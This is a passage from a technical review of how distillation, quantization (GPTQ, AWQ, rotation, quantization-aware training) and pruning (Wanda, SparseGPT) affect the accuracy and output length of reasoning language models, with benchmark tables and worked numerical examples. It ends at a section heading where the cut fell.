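Some of the lowest scores are probably due to answers in the wrong format. T-Eval asks for most answers both as ordinary text and in JSON, a strict data format in which one misplaced bracket can make an answer unreadable. The table shows percentage accuracy on the five skills that T-Eval tests in both formats.

| Skill | Qwen2.5-7B, text | Student, text | Qwen2.5-7B, JSON | Student, JSON |
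|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 95.0 | 44.6 | 53.3 | 54.0 |
| Plan | 67.0 | 42.2 | 66.7 | 22.8 |
| Reason | 63.5 | 54.1 | 57.8 | 42.3 |
| Retrieve | 94.8 | 71.6 | 72.1 | 37.8 |
| Understand | 62.4 | 66.7 | 62.8 | 34.0 |

On the last four skills, the student trailed by an average of 13 points in text and 31 in JSON. On "understand", it did better than the general model in text but much worse in JSON. The pattern was reversed on the instruction task, so JSON was not the only problem.

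A sixth skill, reviewing the result of a tool call, is tested with multiple-choice questions. The general model scored 74.1% and the student 9.2%. Random guessing would score above 9.2% unless the questions had more than ten options, so the student was probably failing to give answers the scoring program could read.

LongGenBench provides even clearer evidence. It requires a model to answer questions from GSM8K and MMLU in one long response. The student scored zero on both sets, although guessing alone would score about 25% on MMLU. A model that solves 92.8% of MATH-500 has not lost primary-school arithmetic, so the zeros must come from how the student answered or how the program scored its answers.

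Models not distilled from R1 had similar trouble. Removing half of Mistral-7B's weights with SparseGPT raised its tool-use score from 25.7% to 39.7% and its score for reviewing results from 1.8% to 77.8%. Pruning probably happened to make Mistral's answers readable, rather than teaching it to review tool calls. Qwen2.5-7B's own scores also include suspicious zeros. A four-bit version scored zero on one set of workflow tasks, while a four-bit version of the smaller Qwen2.5-3B scored 66%.

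Dong and colleagues did not report how many answers were unreadable, so the share of the gap due to format is unknown. They ran every model at a temperature of zero, meaning each model always chose the most probable next token. This makes results repeatable but can trap a reasoning model in loops. An unreadable tool call is still a failure for someone who needs a working agent, but a clearer prompt or software that enforces the format might fix it.

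### A much smaller set of long solutions

Distillation on a smaller scale did less visible damage. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 17,000 long solutions by R1, roughly a fiftieth as many examples as DeepSeek used. The model's AIME 2024 score rose from 16.7% to 56.7% (from five problems to 17), and its LiveCodeBench score from 48.9% to 57.0%.

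They also tested general knowledge (MMLU), school science (ARC-C), instruction following, and primary-school mathematics in several languages (MGSM). For comparison, they repeated the training with solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model. All figures are percentages.

| Model | MMLU | ARC-C | Instructions | MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 74.1 | 49.4 | 78.7 | 42.3 |
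| QwQ-32B-Preview | 71.2 | 49.7 | 42.5 | 19.1 |
| 17,000 R1 solutions, SFT | 73.0 | 49.0 | 77.8 | 33.7 |
| 17,000 R1 solutions, LoRA | 75.5 | 47.3 | 78.4 | 38.7 |
| 17,000 QwQ solutions, SFT | 78.4 | 49.5 | 75.8 | 33.0 |
| 17,000 QwQ solutions, LoRA | 78.5 | 46.7 | 74.1 | 30.6 |
| 7,000 QwQ solutions, SFT | 79.8 | 48.6 | 70.6 | 30.1 |
| 7,000 QwQ solutions, LoRA | 79.1 | 47.4 | 75.4 | 31.1 |

Knowledge and science scores held up, and after training on R1's solutions the model followed instructions almost as well as before. Multilingual mathematics scores fell in every case, by 3.6 to 12.2 points. The original model scored 42.3% on those simple problems, which is oddly low compared with its 84.8% on MATH-500, so the test may partly measure whether a model gives its answer in the expected format.

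These results are compatible with ACBench's. Li and colleagues ran no tool-use or agent tests, and they used a larger model that already followed instructions. Their experiment includes the before-and-after comparison that ACBench lacks, and it shows that a model can learn long reasoning without a broad collapse in its other abilities.

In a smaller experiment, training on 4,618 QwQ solutions raised the student's average score on four mathematics tests from 56.7% to 66.3%. Training on solutions that reached wrong answers still produced 63.1%. Shuffling all the reasoning steps removed the gain, leaving 56.1%. The student seems to have benefited mostly from the order of the argument, with its checks and changes of direction, and much less from the facts in each step.

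Training the same model on short worked solutions from a public dataset lowered its MATH-500 score from 84.8% to 70.4%. SFT can replace a good way of solving problems with a poorer one, even when the new data covers the tested subject.

### Accuracy and the range of solvable problems

A better score after distillation can mean that a model solves new problems or that it more often solves problems it could already solve. Kim and colleagues separate the two by asking the same question many times. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

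1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Averaging p over all problems gives accuracy. Averaging this formula with a large k, usually 256, gives a measure of the range of problems within the model's reach. They offer an example with two models and three problems:

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Accuracy | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.003 | 60% | 85% |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 100% |

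Model A is more accurate, but Model B can solve a wider range of problems. Training that turned Model B into Model A would raise its accuracy but leave it almost unable to solve one problem that it could solve before.

Kim and colleagues found that RL raised accuracy without widening the range of problems a model could solve. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60.6% to 74.2%, but the share of problems it solved within 256 attempts stayed at about 97%. GRPO compares answers to the same question, so a hard question whose eight sampled answers are all wrong has no effect on the update, which depends only on the easier questions.

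To test distillation, the researchers tried to transfer R1-style reasoning without adding new mathematical knowledge. They gave the same model 256 attempts at each of 7,500 training questions and removed the questions it never solved. QwQ-32B then wrote solutions to the rest, and the researchers trained the model on up to four correct solutions per question. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60% to 68%. But as the number of attempts per question increased, the original model caught up with the distilled model and then overtook it.

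DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student, which had the same starting model, did learn to solve a wider range of problems. It solved 70.0% of AIME 2025 within 256 attempts, while the starting model solved 56.7% and no more with 512 attempts. The difference is four problems out of 30, but the student also did better on MATH-500, which makes the result more convincing.

Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation widens a model's range only when it adds knowledge. Their experiment supports a weaker claim, because the two students differed in more than knowledge. DeepSeek's student had a different teacher and learned from about 800,000 examples, while the other learned from at most 30,000. QwQ's solutions may also have contained methods that the small model did not know, even for questions it could sometimes solve. The finding still fits the results for small-scale distillation. Li and colleagues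 found that one attempt by a fine-tuned model was about as good as the best of 2 to 16 attempts by the original.

The student trained only on reasoning patterns may also have lost the ability to solve some hard problems. It never solved seven of the 18 problems that the original model had solved one to four times in 256 attempts. Chance explains part of this. An unchanged model that solves a problem once in every 256 attempts on average has a 37% probability of not solving it in the next 256. For a problem it solves four times as often, the probability is about 2%. Repeating the test on the original model would show how many of the seven were real losses.

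### Reporting what a student loses

DeepSeek's main results for its student models covered mathematics, science and programming, so they could not have revealed a problem with tool use. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, argues that this gap is common. Training a student to match some of a teacher's outputs does little to preserve abilities that those outputs do not use, and matching the teacher's benchmark score cannot show whether the student has kept them.

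Wang proposes that papers on distillation include a "Distillation Loss Statement". It would name the intended use and the main score, list the other abilities that matter for that use, and explain how the developers tested those abilities, which losses they found and why they accepted them. For agents that use tools, Wang suggests tests that include records of tool calls and longer tasks in which the student has to recover from its own mistakes. Wang does not expect a student to keep all of its teacher's behaviour, since some of it may be undesirable.

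The proposal compares the student with its teacher, which would not be enough to detect forgetting. If R1 was weak at calling tools, a student could match it and still have lost a skill its starting model had. The missing test for the 7-billion-parameter student is to run its starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, through ACBench with the same prompts, a few examples of the required format and a count of unreadable answers.

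## Reasoning accuracy after quantization

DeepSeek's distilled models are best at long mathematical reasoning, and they keep most of that ability when their weights are quantized to four bits. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* reports that the 32-billion-parameter model lost less than one point on average. Accuracy fell further with three-bit weights, four-bit activations or a four-bit attention cache, and small models lost ten points or more in these settings. Further training can recover much of the loss, though mainly in the subjects it covers.

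### How GPTQ and AWQ limit rounding errors

Plain rounding treats each weight separately. GPTQ rounds a layer's weights one after another, and after each one it adjusts the remaining weights to keep the layer's output on the calibration text close to the original.

Suppose two weights of 0.14 multiply inputs that are nearly always equal, and the quantization grid has steps of 0.1. Together the weights contribute 0.28 times the input. Plain rounding turns both into 0.1, for a total of 0.20. GPTQ rounds the first weight to 0.1, which leaves the total 0.04 short, so it adds 0.04 to the second. That weight is now 0.18 and rounds to 0.2. The total is then 0.30, an error of 0.02 instead of the 0.08 from plain rounding.

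If rounding lowers the first weight by e, the best correction to the second is

e · E[x₁x₂] / E[x₂²]

where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs and E is the average over the calibration text. When the inputs are unrelated and their product averages zero, there is nothing to correct. With thousands of weights, GPTQ does the same calculation using a matrix of these averages.

Because the corrections depend on the calibration text, a poor choice of text can lower accuracy. Liu and colleagues quantized the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 student to three bits with GPTQ. The quantized model averaged 38.1% on five reasoning tests when calibrated on a reasoning model's solutions to mathematics problems, and 28.3% when calibrated on Wikipedia text.

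AWQ reduces the effect of rounding on weights that multiply large activations. It multiplies these weights by a factor before rounding and divides the matching activations by the same factor, which leaves the product unchanged apart from rounding. Suppose a weight of 0.14 multiplies an activation of 10. Rounding the weight to 0.1 changes the product from 1.4 to 1.0. With a factor of 2, the weight becomes 0.28, which rounds to 0.3, and the activation becomes 5. The product is then 1.5, so the error falls from 0.4 to 0.1.

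A factor that is too large would stretch the grid, making it coarser for the other weights in the group. AWQ therefore uses calibration text to set how closely the factors follow the size of the activations. It never adjusts one weight to compensate for another. It was also less sensitive to the calibration text, and its average in the same comparison changed only from 32.8% to 34.6%.

### Activations, the attention cache and rotation

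Engineers can spend hours correcting weights before anyone uses the model, but the software has to round activations as the model runs. Outlier activations usually occur in a few channels (positions in the list of activations).

Errors in the attention cache persist because every later token reuses the stored keys and values. Keys are particularly hard to quantize. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *ReQAT* that keys also have outlier channels, and that the model marks each token's position by rotating pairs of channels by an angle that depends on it. The size of a channel's values can therefore change from one token to the next.

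A different kind of rotation helps with outliers by mixing all the channels together. Take four activations, 8.0, 0.4, −0.4 and 0.8. They span a range of 8.4, so a four-bit grid has steps of 0.56. Multiplying them by a Hadamard matrix, a fixed pattern of plus and minus signs with a scaling factor, gives 4.4, 3.2, 4.0 and 4.4. These span 1.2, and the steps shrink to 0.08. Rotating the weights to match leaves the layer's output unchanged before rounding:

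(XH)(HᵀWᵀ) = XWᵀ

Here X is the activations, W is the weights and H is the Hadamard matrix. QuaRot uses fixed Hadamard rotations, while FlatQuant learns a separate transformation for each layer.

Rotation can also fail badly. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter R1 students have huge outliers in the constants added when computing keys and values. With a four-bit cache, QuaRot reduced their average accuracies to 2.5% and 6.3%. A simplified version of another method, KVQuant, rounded the keys before adding those constants and kept the averages at 47.4% and 61.6%, within two points of the originals, so the four-bit cache alone did not cause the drop.

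### Losses by model size and bit-width

The averages in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* cover AIME, MATH-500, GSM8K, GPQA-Diamond and LiveCodeBench. The table gives each R1 student's uncompressed average and the change in points after quantization. Liu and colleagues used AWQ for the weight-only columns and FlatQuant for the other two.

| Student | BF16 | 4-bit weights | 3-bit weights | W8A8KV8 | W4A4KV4 |
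|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5B | 48.72 | −1.36 | −16.58 | −0.41 | −10.33 |
| Qwen, 7B | 63.30 | −1.13 | −6.76 | +0.88 | −10.36 |
| Qwen, 14B | 71.88 | −1.94 | −5.31 | −1.28 | −4.46 |
| Qwen, 32B | 74.49 | −0.82 | −3.23 | +0.05 | −2.33 |
| Llama, 8B | 59.70 | −3.41 | −13.39 | −0.08 | −5.81 |
| Llama, 70B | 74.08 | −2.59 | −7.23 | +0.36 | −3.42 |

The 7-billion-parameter model's gain in the eight-bit column is probably noise, since quantization is unlikely to have improved the model. Differences of about one point therefore mean little, including the 32-billion-parameter model's loss of 0.82 with four-bit weights. The three-bit losses are too large and consistent to dismiss as noise.

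Larger models lost less accuracy within each family, but not always across families. With three-bit weights, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model lost more than twice as much as a Qwen model half its size. The loss also depended on the quantization method. At W4A4KV4, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 4.80 points with QuaRot and 12.19 with MXFP4, a four-bit floating-point format in which each block of 32 numbers shares a scale.

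When memory is fixed, a large model at low precision can still be a better choice than a smaller one at higher precision. At three bits, the 32-billion-parameter student takes up about 14.5 gigabytes, roughly the same as the 7-billion-parameter student in BF16, but it scored around 17 points higher on LiveCodeBench. *1-Bit Wonder* compared models trained to fit the same memory and found that a much larger model with one-bit weights did best on many generation tasks, including reasoning and coding.

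### Harder problems lose more

Averages hide a steep gradient by difficulty. These are the Qwen students' scores before and after W4A4KV4 quantization with FlatQuant:

| Student | AIME, 2022–2025 | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 21.7 → 10.0 | 84.4 → 64.8 | 84.6 → 78.6 |
| 7B | 45.0 → 25.0 | 94.6 → 82.8 | 91.4 → 90.8 |
| 14B | 55.8 → 47.5 | 94.6 → 93.4 | 93.9 → 93.4 |
| 32B | 61.7 → 57.5 | 96.4 → 95.0 | 94.4 → 94.4 |

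The largest of these models lost 4.17 points on AIME, 1.40 on MATH-500 and none on GSM8K. Its AIME loss is five problems out of 120, which could be chance by itself, but the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models also lost the most on AIME and the least on GSM8K. The smallest model lost more points on MATH-500 than on AIME only because its AIME score was low to begin with. It lost more than half of its correct answers on AIME and just under a quarter on MATH-500.

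Difficulty is still an imperfect guide. The 32-billion-parameter model lost nothing on LiveCodeBench and 6.1 points on GPQA-Diamond, more than on AIME.

Short-answer tests can show almost none of the damage. In *What Makes Low-Bit Quantization-Aware Training Work for Reasoning LLMs?*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026) quantized the 1.5-billion-parameter student to three bits with GPTQ. Its score fell 11.7 points on AIME and 12.8 on MATH-500, but only 1.0 on WinoGrande and 3.1 on HellaSwag, two multiple-choice tests of common sense.

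### Whether RL makes a model more fragile

Liu and colleagues also concluded that models trained with RL tolerate quantization less well than distilled ones. Their evidence is one pair of models, QwQ-32B and the 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. With three-bit AWQ weights, QwQ lost 15 points on AIME and the distilled model lost 10. They speculate that distillation passes on general, stable ways of reasoning, while RL produces specialised behaviour that small disturbances can disrupt.

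Their results are less consistent than this conclusion suggests. The table shows how the five-test average changed with every method they tried at three and four bits, except the four-bit cache, which hurt neither model.

| Setting | Method | R1 student | QwQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | AWQ | −0.82 | −1.57 |
| 4-bit weights | GPTQ | −1.76 | −0.09 |
| 3-bit weights | AWQ | −3.23 | −5.23 |
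| 3-bit weights | GPTQ | −4.77 | −2.18 |
| 3-bit cache | KVQuant, simplified | −3.15 | −5.42 |
| 3-bit cache | QuaRot | −2.19 | −4.43 |
| W4A4KV4 | MXFP4 | −12.19 | −16.67 |
| W4A4KV4 | QuaRot | −4.80 | −7.07 |
| W4A4KV4 | FlatQuant | −2.33 | −0.84 |

QwQ lost more accuracy in six cases and less in three. One of those three used FlatQuant, the best method for W4A4KV4. If RL had made QwQ's reasoning inherently fragile, QwQ should have lost more with every quantization method.

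Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, also quantized QwQ to three bits with GPTQ and found an average loss of 6.4 points, compared with 2.2 in the earlier study. This difference between two measurements of nominally the same model is larger than the gap between QwQ and the student in most rows of the table, which makes the comparison between them less clear.

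The two models also differ in their training data and their starting scores. QwQ solved 73.3% of the AIME problems before quantization and the student 61.7%, so QwQ's score had further to fall. QwQ lost 0.09 points with four-bit GPTQ weights, which is evidence against the idea that coarse rounding erases RL's small weight updates. *RL's Razor* found that BF16 could barely represent these updates. A fair test would be to train one model both ways to the same accuracy and then quantize both versions.

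### Whether quantized models reason for longer

A quantized model is cheaper per token, but it could lose that advantage by writing more tokens. Liu and colleagues and Lotfi and colleagues both found that output length stayed close to the original under mild quantization, and that small models wrote longer answers under aggressive quantization. They summarized their results differently. Liu and colleagues reported that output length was mostly unchanged, whereas Lotfi and colleagues, in June 2026, reported that quantized models reason for longer.

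The table gives average lengths from the later study, in thousands of tokens.

| Model | BF16 | 3-bit GPTQ | 3-bit AWQ | W4A4KV4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 student, Qwen 1.5B | 11.2 | 15.0 | 28.0 | 15.0 |
| R1 student, Qwen 7B | 9.0 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 14.0 |
| R1 student, Qwen 14B | 8.5 | 8.3 | 9.7 | 8.4 |
| R1 student, Llama 8B | 9.6 | 12.7 | 10.1 | 10.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 9.9 | 10.3 | 10.5 | not given |

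The extreme case is the 1.5-billion-parameter model with three-bit AWQ weights. On MATH-500, its answers grew from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens while its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 47.0%. The 14-billion-parameter model's answers hardly changed in length, even with four-bit activations and cache.

Lotfi and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify the small model's errors on MATH-500, after adjusting GPT-5's instructions until it agreed with human labels more than 95% of the time. They counted an error as "overthinking" if the model reached the right answer but failed to commit to it. The uncompressed model made 72 errors, 19 of them from overthinking. The three-bit AWQ version made 265, 139 of them from overthinking. Other errors also rose, from 53 to 126, so overthinking accounts for only part of the increase.

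They then tried to discourage the habit without any training. They listed 50 tokens that signal hesitation or a change of direction, such as "Wait", "But" and "maybe", and subtracted a fixed penalty λ from their scores before the model chose each token. The software turns scores into probabilities through an exponential, so at a temperature of 1 a penalty of 1 multiplies a token's odds by e⁻¹, or 0.37. If "Wait" had a probability of 30% and no other listed token was likely, this penalty would reduce it to about 14%.

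Averaged over six kinds of quantization in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the penalty shortened answers by 12% to 23%, depending on its strength, and accuracy held steady or rose slightly. The three-bit AWQ version gained most:

| 1.5B student, 3-bit AWQ | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, five tests | 29.0% | 35.2% |
| Average length, tokens | 28,000 | 21,600 |
| MATH-500 accuracy | 47.0% | 61.2% |
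| MATH-500 overthinking errors | 139 | 58 |

Even so, the model remained far below the uncompressed average of 48.5%. Across all five models under the harshest quantization, the penalty shortened answers by 4% to 28% and changed average accuracy by between −0.2 and +6.2 points. These figures probably overstate the accuracy gains, because the researchers picked the best penalty strength for each configuration after seeing the results. The uncompressed models also gained 0.8 to 3.4 points from the penalty, which suggests that some of the benefit is unrelated to quantization.

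The control experiments are more convincing. Penalising 50 random tokens had almost no effect, while raising the probability of the hesitation tokens lengthened answers by up to 445% and cut accuracy by up to 34%.

### Confident and uncertain tokens

Lotfi and colleagues chose their approach after comparing the original small model with its three-bit version, token by token on the same text. The divergence between the two models' predictions, KL(original ‖ quantized), was largest where the original model's next-token predictions were least certain. Words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" were among the tokens with the largest average divergence. Predictions for mathematical symbols and formatting hardly changed.

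Lee and colleagues instead traced failures to tokens the model was confident about, mostly digits and operators. They tested four-bit floating-point models by having the BF16 version generate some of the tokens and the quantized version generate the rest. Accuracy recovered substantially when BF16 generated the confident tokens, but little when it generated the uncertain ones. Adding random noise to the most confident quarter of predictions also hurt AIME 2025 results much more than adding it to the least confident quarter.

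These results are compatible because a large change in probabilities doesn't always have large consequences. If rounding changes "so" to "thus", the argument is usually still correct, but one wrong digit can make it incorrect. Lee and colleagues found that quantization rarely changed which digit was most probable, but it made the alternatives slightly more likely, and a long solution gives the model many chances to pick one. In the small AWQ model, overthinking errors and other errors each rose by dozens, which fits a mixture of both problems.

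The sampling rule also affects how often confident tokens go wrong. Liu et al. and Lotfi et al. both used top-p sampling at 0.95, which restricts the model to the most probable tokens that together reach 95%. A digit with a probability of 96% is then certain to be chosen, and the model could choose a different one only if that probability fell below 95%.

### Training choices that affect later robustness

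Two models with the same uncompressed accuracy can respond differently to quantization because of how they were trained. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) used GPTQ to quantize hundreds of checkpoints from six open training projects to three and four bits, and measured how much prediction error rose. The models had up to 32 billion parameters and were trained on up to 15 trillion tokens.

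In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the damage from quantization stayed nearly flat for trillions of tokens while the learning rate was constant, then rose sharply when the developers lowered the learning rate to finish training. Earlier research had suggested that models become harder to quantize as they train on more data. To separate the effects of data and learning rate, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model on budgets from about 10 billion to 100 billion tokens. After the learning rate had come down, quantization did similar damage to all the versions.

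Their proposed explanation concerns the shape of the loss, the error that training minimises. Near the end of training, changing the weights by a small amount δ raises the loss by roughly

½ · δᵀHδ

where H is the Hessian, which describes how sharply the loss curves around the current weights. If the curvature is four times as large, the same rounding error does four times as much damage. In the small model, curvature surged as the learning rate fell, in step with the damage from quantization. That is a correlation, and the researchers present the causal link as a hypothesis.

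Developers can still train models in ways that reduce the damage from quantization. Among models with similar loss before compression, those trained with a higher peak learning rate degraded less when quantized. Averaging checkpoints also helped. In full precision, the average of several checkpoints from training at a constant learning rate was slightly worse than a conventionally finished model, but it was better once both had three-bit weights.

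Post-training changed SmolLM3's robustness to quantization again. The stage that introduced general reasoning greatly increased the damage from three-bit weights, and later fine-tuning reduced it. The released model, a weighted average of the final fine-tuned version (90%) and a checkpoint from the reasoning stage (10%), was more robust than either. These measurements used prediction error and 12 standard benchmarks, so it is still unclear whether averaging protects long chains of thought equally well.

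### Quantization-aware training

Developers can also use quantization-aware training (QAT) to adapt a finished model to the rounding. The software keeps a full-precision copy of every weight. At each training step, it rounds these copies, measures the model's error with the rounded values, and applies the resulting corrections to the full-precision copies. For example, if a copy is 0.14 and weights are rounded to the nearest 0.1, the model runs with 0.1. If a larger weight would reduce the error, training might raise the copy to 0.16, and the model would then run with 0.2.

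A tiny change to the copy usually does not change the rounded value, so the true slope is zero almost everywhere and cannot be used to update the weights. QAT therefore uses an approximation called the straight-through estimator, which treats the rounded weight as if it changed by the same amount as the copy.

In January 2026, Lv and colleagues compared methods of quantization-aware training (QAT) for reasoning models. Rounding Qwen3-4B's weights to three bits, with no further training, cut its average on AIME, MATH-500 and GSM8K from 82.9% to 0.8%. QAT on written solutions raised the average to 61.5%, and training the quantized model to match the original model's output probabilities raised it to 73.6%. The original model's output also assigns probability to plausible alternatives, which the researchers suggest gives a smoother training signal than a single fixed answer.

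On the 1.5-billion-parameter student with plainly rounded three-bit weights, RL alone raised average accuracy only from 10.4% to 10.8%, because the model produced too few correct answers to reward. After distillation had repaired the model, RL added 1.3 points. Kumar, Webb and colleagues, in *The Impact of Quantization on Large Reasoning Model Reinforcement Learning*, likewise found that quantizing a model during RL harmed its learning.

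The full recipe starts from GPTQ weights, then applies distillation and finally RL. The table gives average accuracy on the same five tests that Liu and colleagues used.

| Model | BF16 | 3-bit GPTQ | 3-bit QAT | 2-bit GPTQ | 2-bit QAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 41.1 | 12.6 | 31.7 | 0.3 | 15.3 |
| R1 student, 1.5B | 48.7 | 38.1 | 43.3 | 5.7 | 28.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.6 | 55.0 | 62.4 | 6.2 | 41.9 |

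Two-bit GPTQ destroyed the accuracy of all three models, and QAT restored only part of it. The recovery was mostly in mathematics, the subject of the QAT training data. Two-bit Qwen3-4B recovered to 78.3% on MATH-500, but it scored 25.4% on GPQA-Diamond, about what guessing would give, and zero on LiveCodeBench, down from 48.4% before quantization. Like other training on narrow data, QAT can leave a model strong in one subject and weak in the rest.

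*QUASAR* (Counathe, Athiwaratkun and colleagues, 2026) changes how QAT rounds weights. Ordinary QAT rounds each group of weights to a grid that runs from the group's smallest weight to its largest. At every training step, QUASAR tries 15 ranges, none wider than this. A narrower range increases the error on extreme weights but makes the grid finer for the rest. QUASAR then adjusts the grid's spacing and offset to fit the weights that matter most to the loss, and keeps the best result. The search lengthened each training step by 1.4%.

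The researchers distilled Qwen3-4B-Thinking into versions of itself with fewer bits, using a mixture of general data. These are averages over eight tests of reasoning, coding and long texts, on which the original scored 68.4%:

| Weights | GPTQ | Ordinary QAT | QUASAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 65.7 | 65.2 | 66.1 |
| 3 bits | 54.1 | 55.0 | 59.5 |
| 2 bits | 1.8 | 20.5 | 34.8 |

At four bits, training barely improved accuracy over GPTQ without training. It helped more below four bits, but still left a substantial gap to the original model. Broader data seems to have helped with coding, since the two-bit model scored 23.4% on LiveCodeBench, though this was far below the original's 74.6%.

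QAT can seem more effective than it is if the model also learns something new from the training data. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the 14-billion-parameter R1 student in BF16, then continued with QAT on the same solutions while rewarding confidence in tokens that were already nearly certain. With four-bit weights, activations and cache, the quantized model scored 65.9% on AIME, compared with 56.8% for the original student. But the BF16 model scored 65.5% after ordinary fine-tuning with the same training budget. QAT had recovered the loss from quantization, and nearly all of the improvement over the original student came from the extra training.

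### Newer models in late 2026

Four-bit activations are still the difficult part of quantizing newer models. *CodeQuant2* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested three reasoning models in November. Its method combines rotation and scaling with unevenly spaced weight values, and gives more of these values to the weight matrices that need them. It also calibrates on the start of the model's own reasoning, because activations fluctuated about 20% more in the first 30 tokens of a chain of thought than in ordinary answers. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2026.

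| Model | BF16 | QuaRot, W4A4 | CodeQuant2, W4A4 | CodeQuant2, W4A8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 70.8 | 0.0 | 61.3 | 69.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.6 | 0.4 | 50.4 | 64.6 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 25.0 | 12.9 | 25.0 | 26.7 |

The losses almost disappeared with eight-bit activations. With four-bit activations, both Qwen models still lost about 10 to 14 points, although Qwen3-4B-Thinking's GSM8K score fell only from 95.2% to 93.8%. The method left some weight matrices unquantized, so these results can't be compared directly with the R1 students' W4A4KV4 scores.

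Counathe and colleagues tested newer models on ten hard reasoning, coding and long-text tasks. The compressed versions of Qwen3.5-9B below use NVFP4, Nvidia's four-bit floating-point format, for weights and activations. The compressed Gemma versions use four-bit integers for the weights.

| Model | BF16 | No further training | Other QAT | QUASAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 60.9 | 39.4 (GPTQ) | 52.6 (ordinary) | 55.7 |
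| Gemma-4 E4B | 38.1 | 31.9 (plain rounding) | 34.0 (Google's) | 35.8 |

QUASAR lost its lead over Google's version of Gemma in another popular four-bit format, where both averaged 35.6%. Muse-Glimmer-30B, a larger model from Meta, had less accuracy to recover because GPTQ reduced its average only from 57.4% to 55.2%.

A quantized model can match the original closely on ordinary text and still do much worse at long reasoning. On held-out text, the GPTQ version of Qwen3.5-9B had next-token probabilities closer to the original's than the ordinary QAT version did, with a KL divergence of 0.029 against 0.033. But on AIME 2025 the GPTQ version scored 29.9%, compared with 65.3% for the QAT version and 74.5% for the original. The versions quantized without further training often failed to finish their long answers.

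## Pruned reasoning models that fail to stop

Heavily pruned reasoning models often run out of tokens before giving an answer, as some quantized models do. In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues reported that raising the sparsity of the 7-billion-parameter R1 student from 50% to 60% worsened its MATH-500 results almost entirely because it left more answers unfinished. They argue that much of the damage from moderate pruning is a failure to stop and that the ability to reason largely survives. Their results support this better for MATH-500 than for harder problems.

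### How Wanda and SparseGPT choose weights

Wanda and SparseGPT both prune a model one layer at a time, with the goal of minimising ‖(W − Ŵ)X‖², the error that the pruned weights Ŵ cause in the layer's output for the calibration activations X. The best values for the remaining weights depend on which weights are removed, so finding the best solution is impractical for a large layer and both methods approximate it.

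Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced Wanda in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*. It gives the weight that connects input j to output i the score

|Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖₂

The second factor is the square root of the sum of input j's squared values over all calibration tokens. The input's size matters because a few inputs in large language models are about 100 times larger than the others. Wanda removes the weights with the lowest scores and leaves the rest unchanged. It ranks the weights separately for each output, so every output loses the same share of its weights. Sun and colleagues found that in language models, though not in image classifiers, this worked better than ranking all of a layer's weights together.

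Frantar and Alistarh (2023) had already described a more elaborate method in *SparseGPT*. It adjusts the surviving weights to make up for each removal, much as GPTQ does for rounding errors. After the best adjustment, removing weight m adds an error of

wₘ² / [H⁻¹]ₘₘ

where H = XXᵀ records how large the inputs are and how closely they vary together. If another input nearly duplicates this one, that input's weight can take over and the error is small.

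Suppose an output has three weights: A is 0.4, B is 0.5 and C is 0.3. Each input has an average square of 1. The inputs to A and B usually rise and fall together, with an average product of 0.9, while the input to C is unrelated to either.

| Weight removed | Error with no adjustment | Error after adjusting the others |
|---|---|---|
| A (0.4) | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| B (0.5) | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| C (0.3) | 0.09 | 0.09 |

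Wanda would remove C. SparseGPT would remove A and raise B to 0.86, which leaves a third of the error. If all the inputs were unrelated, SparseGPT's error would be the square of Wanda's score, so both methods would rank the weights in the same order.

Computing exact adjustments would take too long in a large model because each output loses different weights and needs its own matrix calculation. SparseGPT therefore goes through the inputs in a fixed order, adjusts only the weights it has not yet reached, and chooses which weights to remove one block of 128 inputs at a time. In the example, B could make up for the loss of A only if A came earlier in the order.

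SparseGPT's adjustments to the remaining weights made little difference on short tests. Sun and colleagues removed half the weights from LLaMA-7B, an older general model that averaged 60.0% on seven tests before pruning. It scored 54.9% with SparseGPT, 54.2% with Wanda and 46.9% when they removed the smallest weights. The 65-billion-parameter version lost less than one point with either SparseGPT or Wanda.

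### Single weights and whole structures

These methods can zero a weight anywhere in a matrix. Structured pruning instead removes whole rows, columns, attention heads or layers. This leaves a smaller ordinary network that runs faster without special hardware, but it also removes useful weights along with the useless ones. Frantar and Alistarh give the example of ResNet-50, an image classifier. Good methods can easily remove 90% of its weights individually, but removing more than half in whole columns without losing accuracy is difficult even with extensive retraining.

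Nguyen and colleagues studied only the removal of individual weights, so it is unclear whether removing whole structures causes the same failure.

### Unfinished and wrong answers

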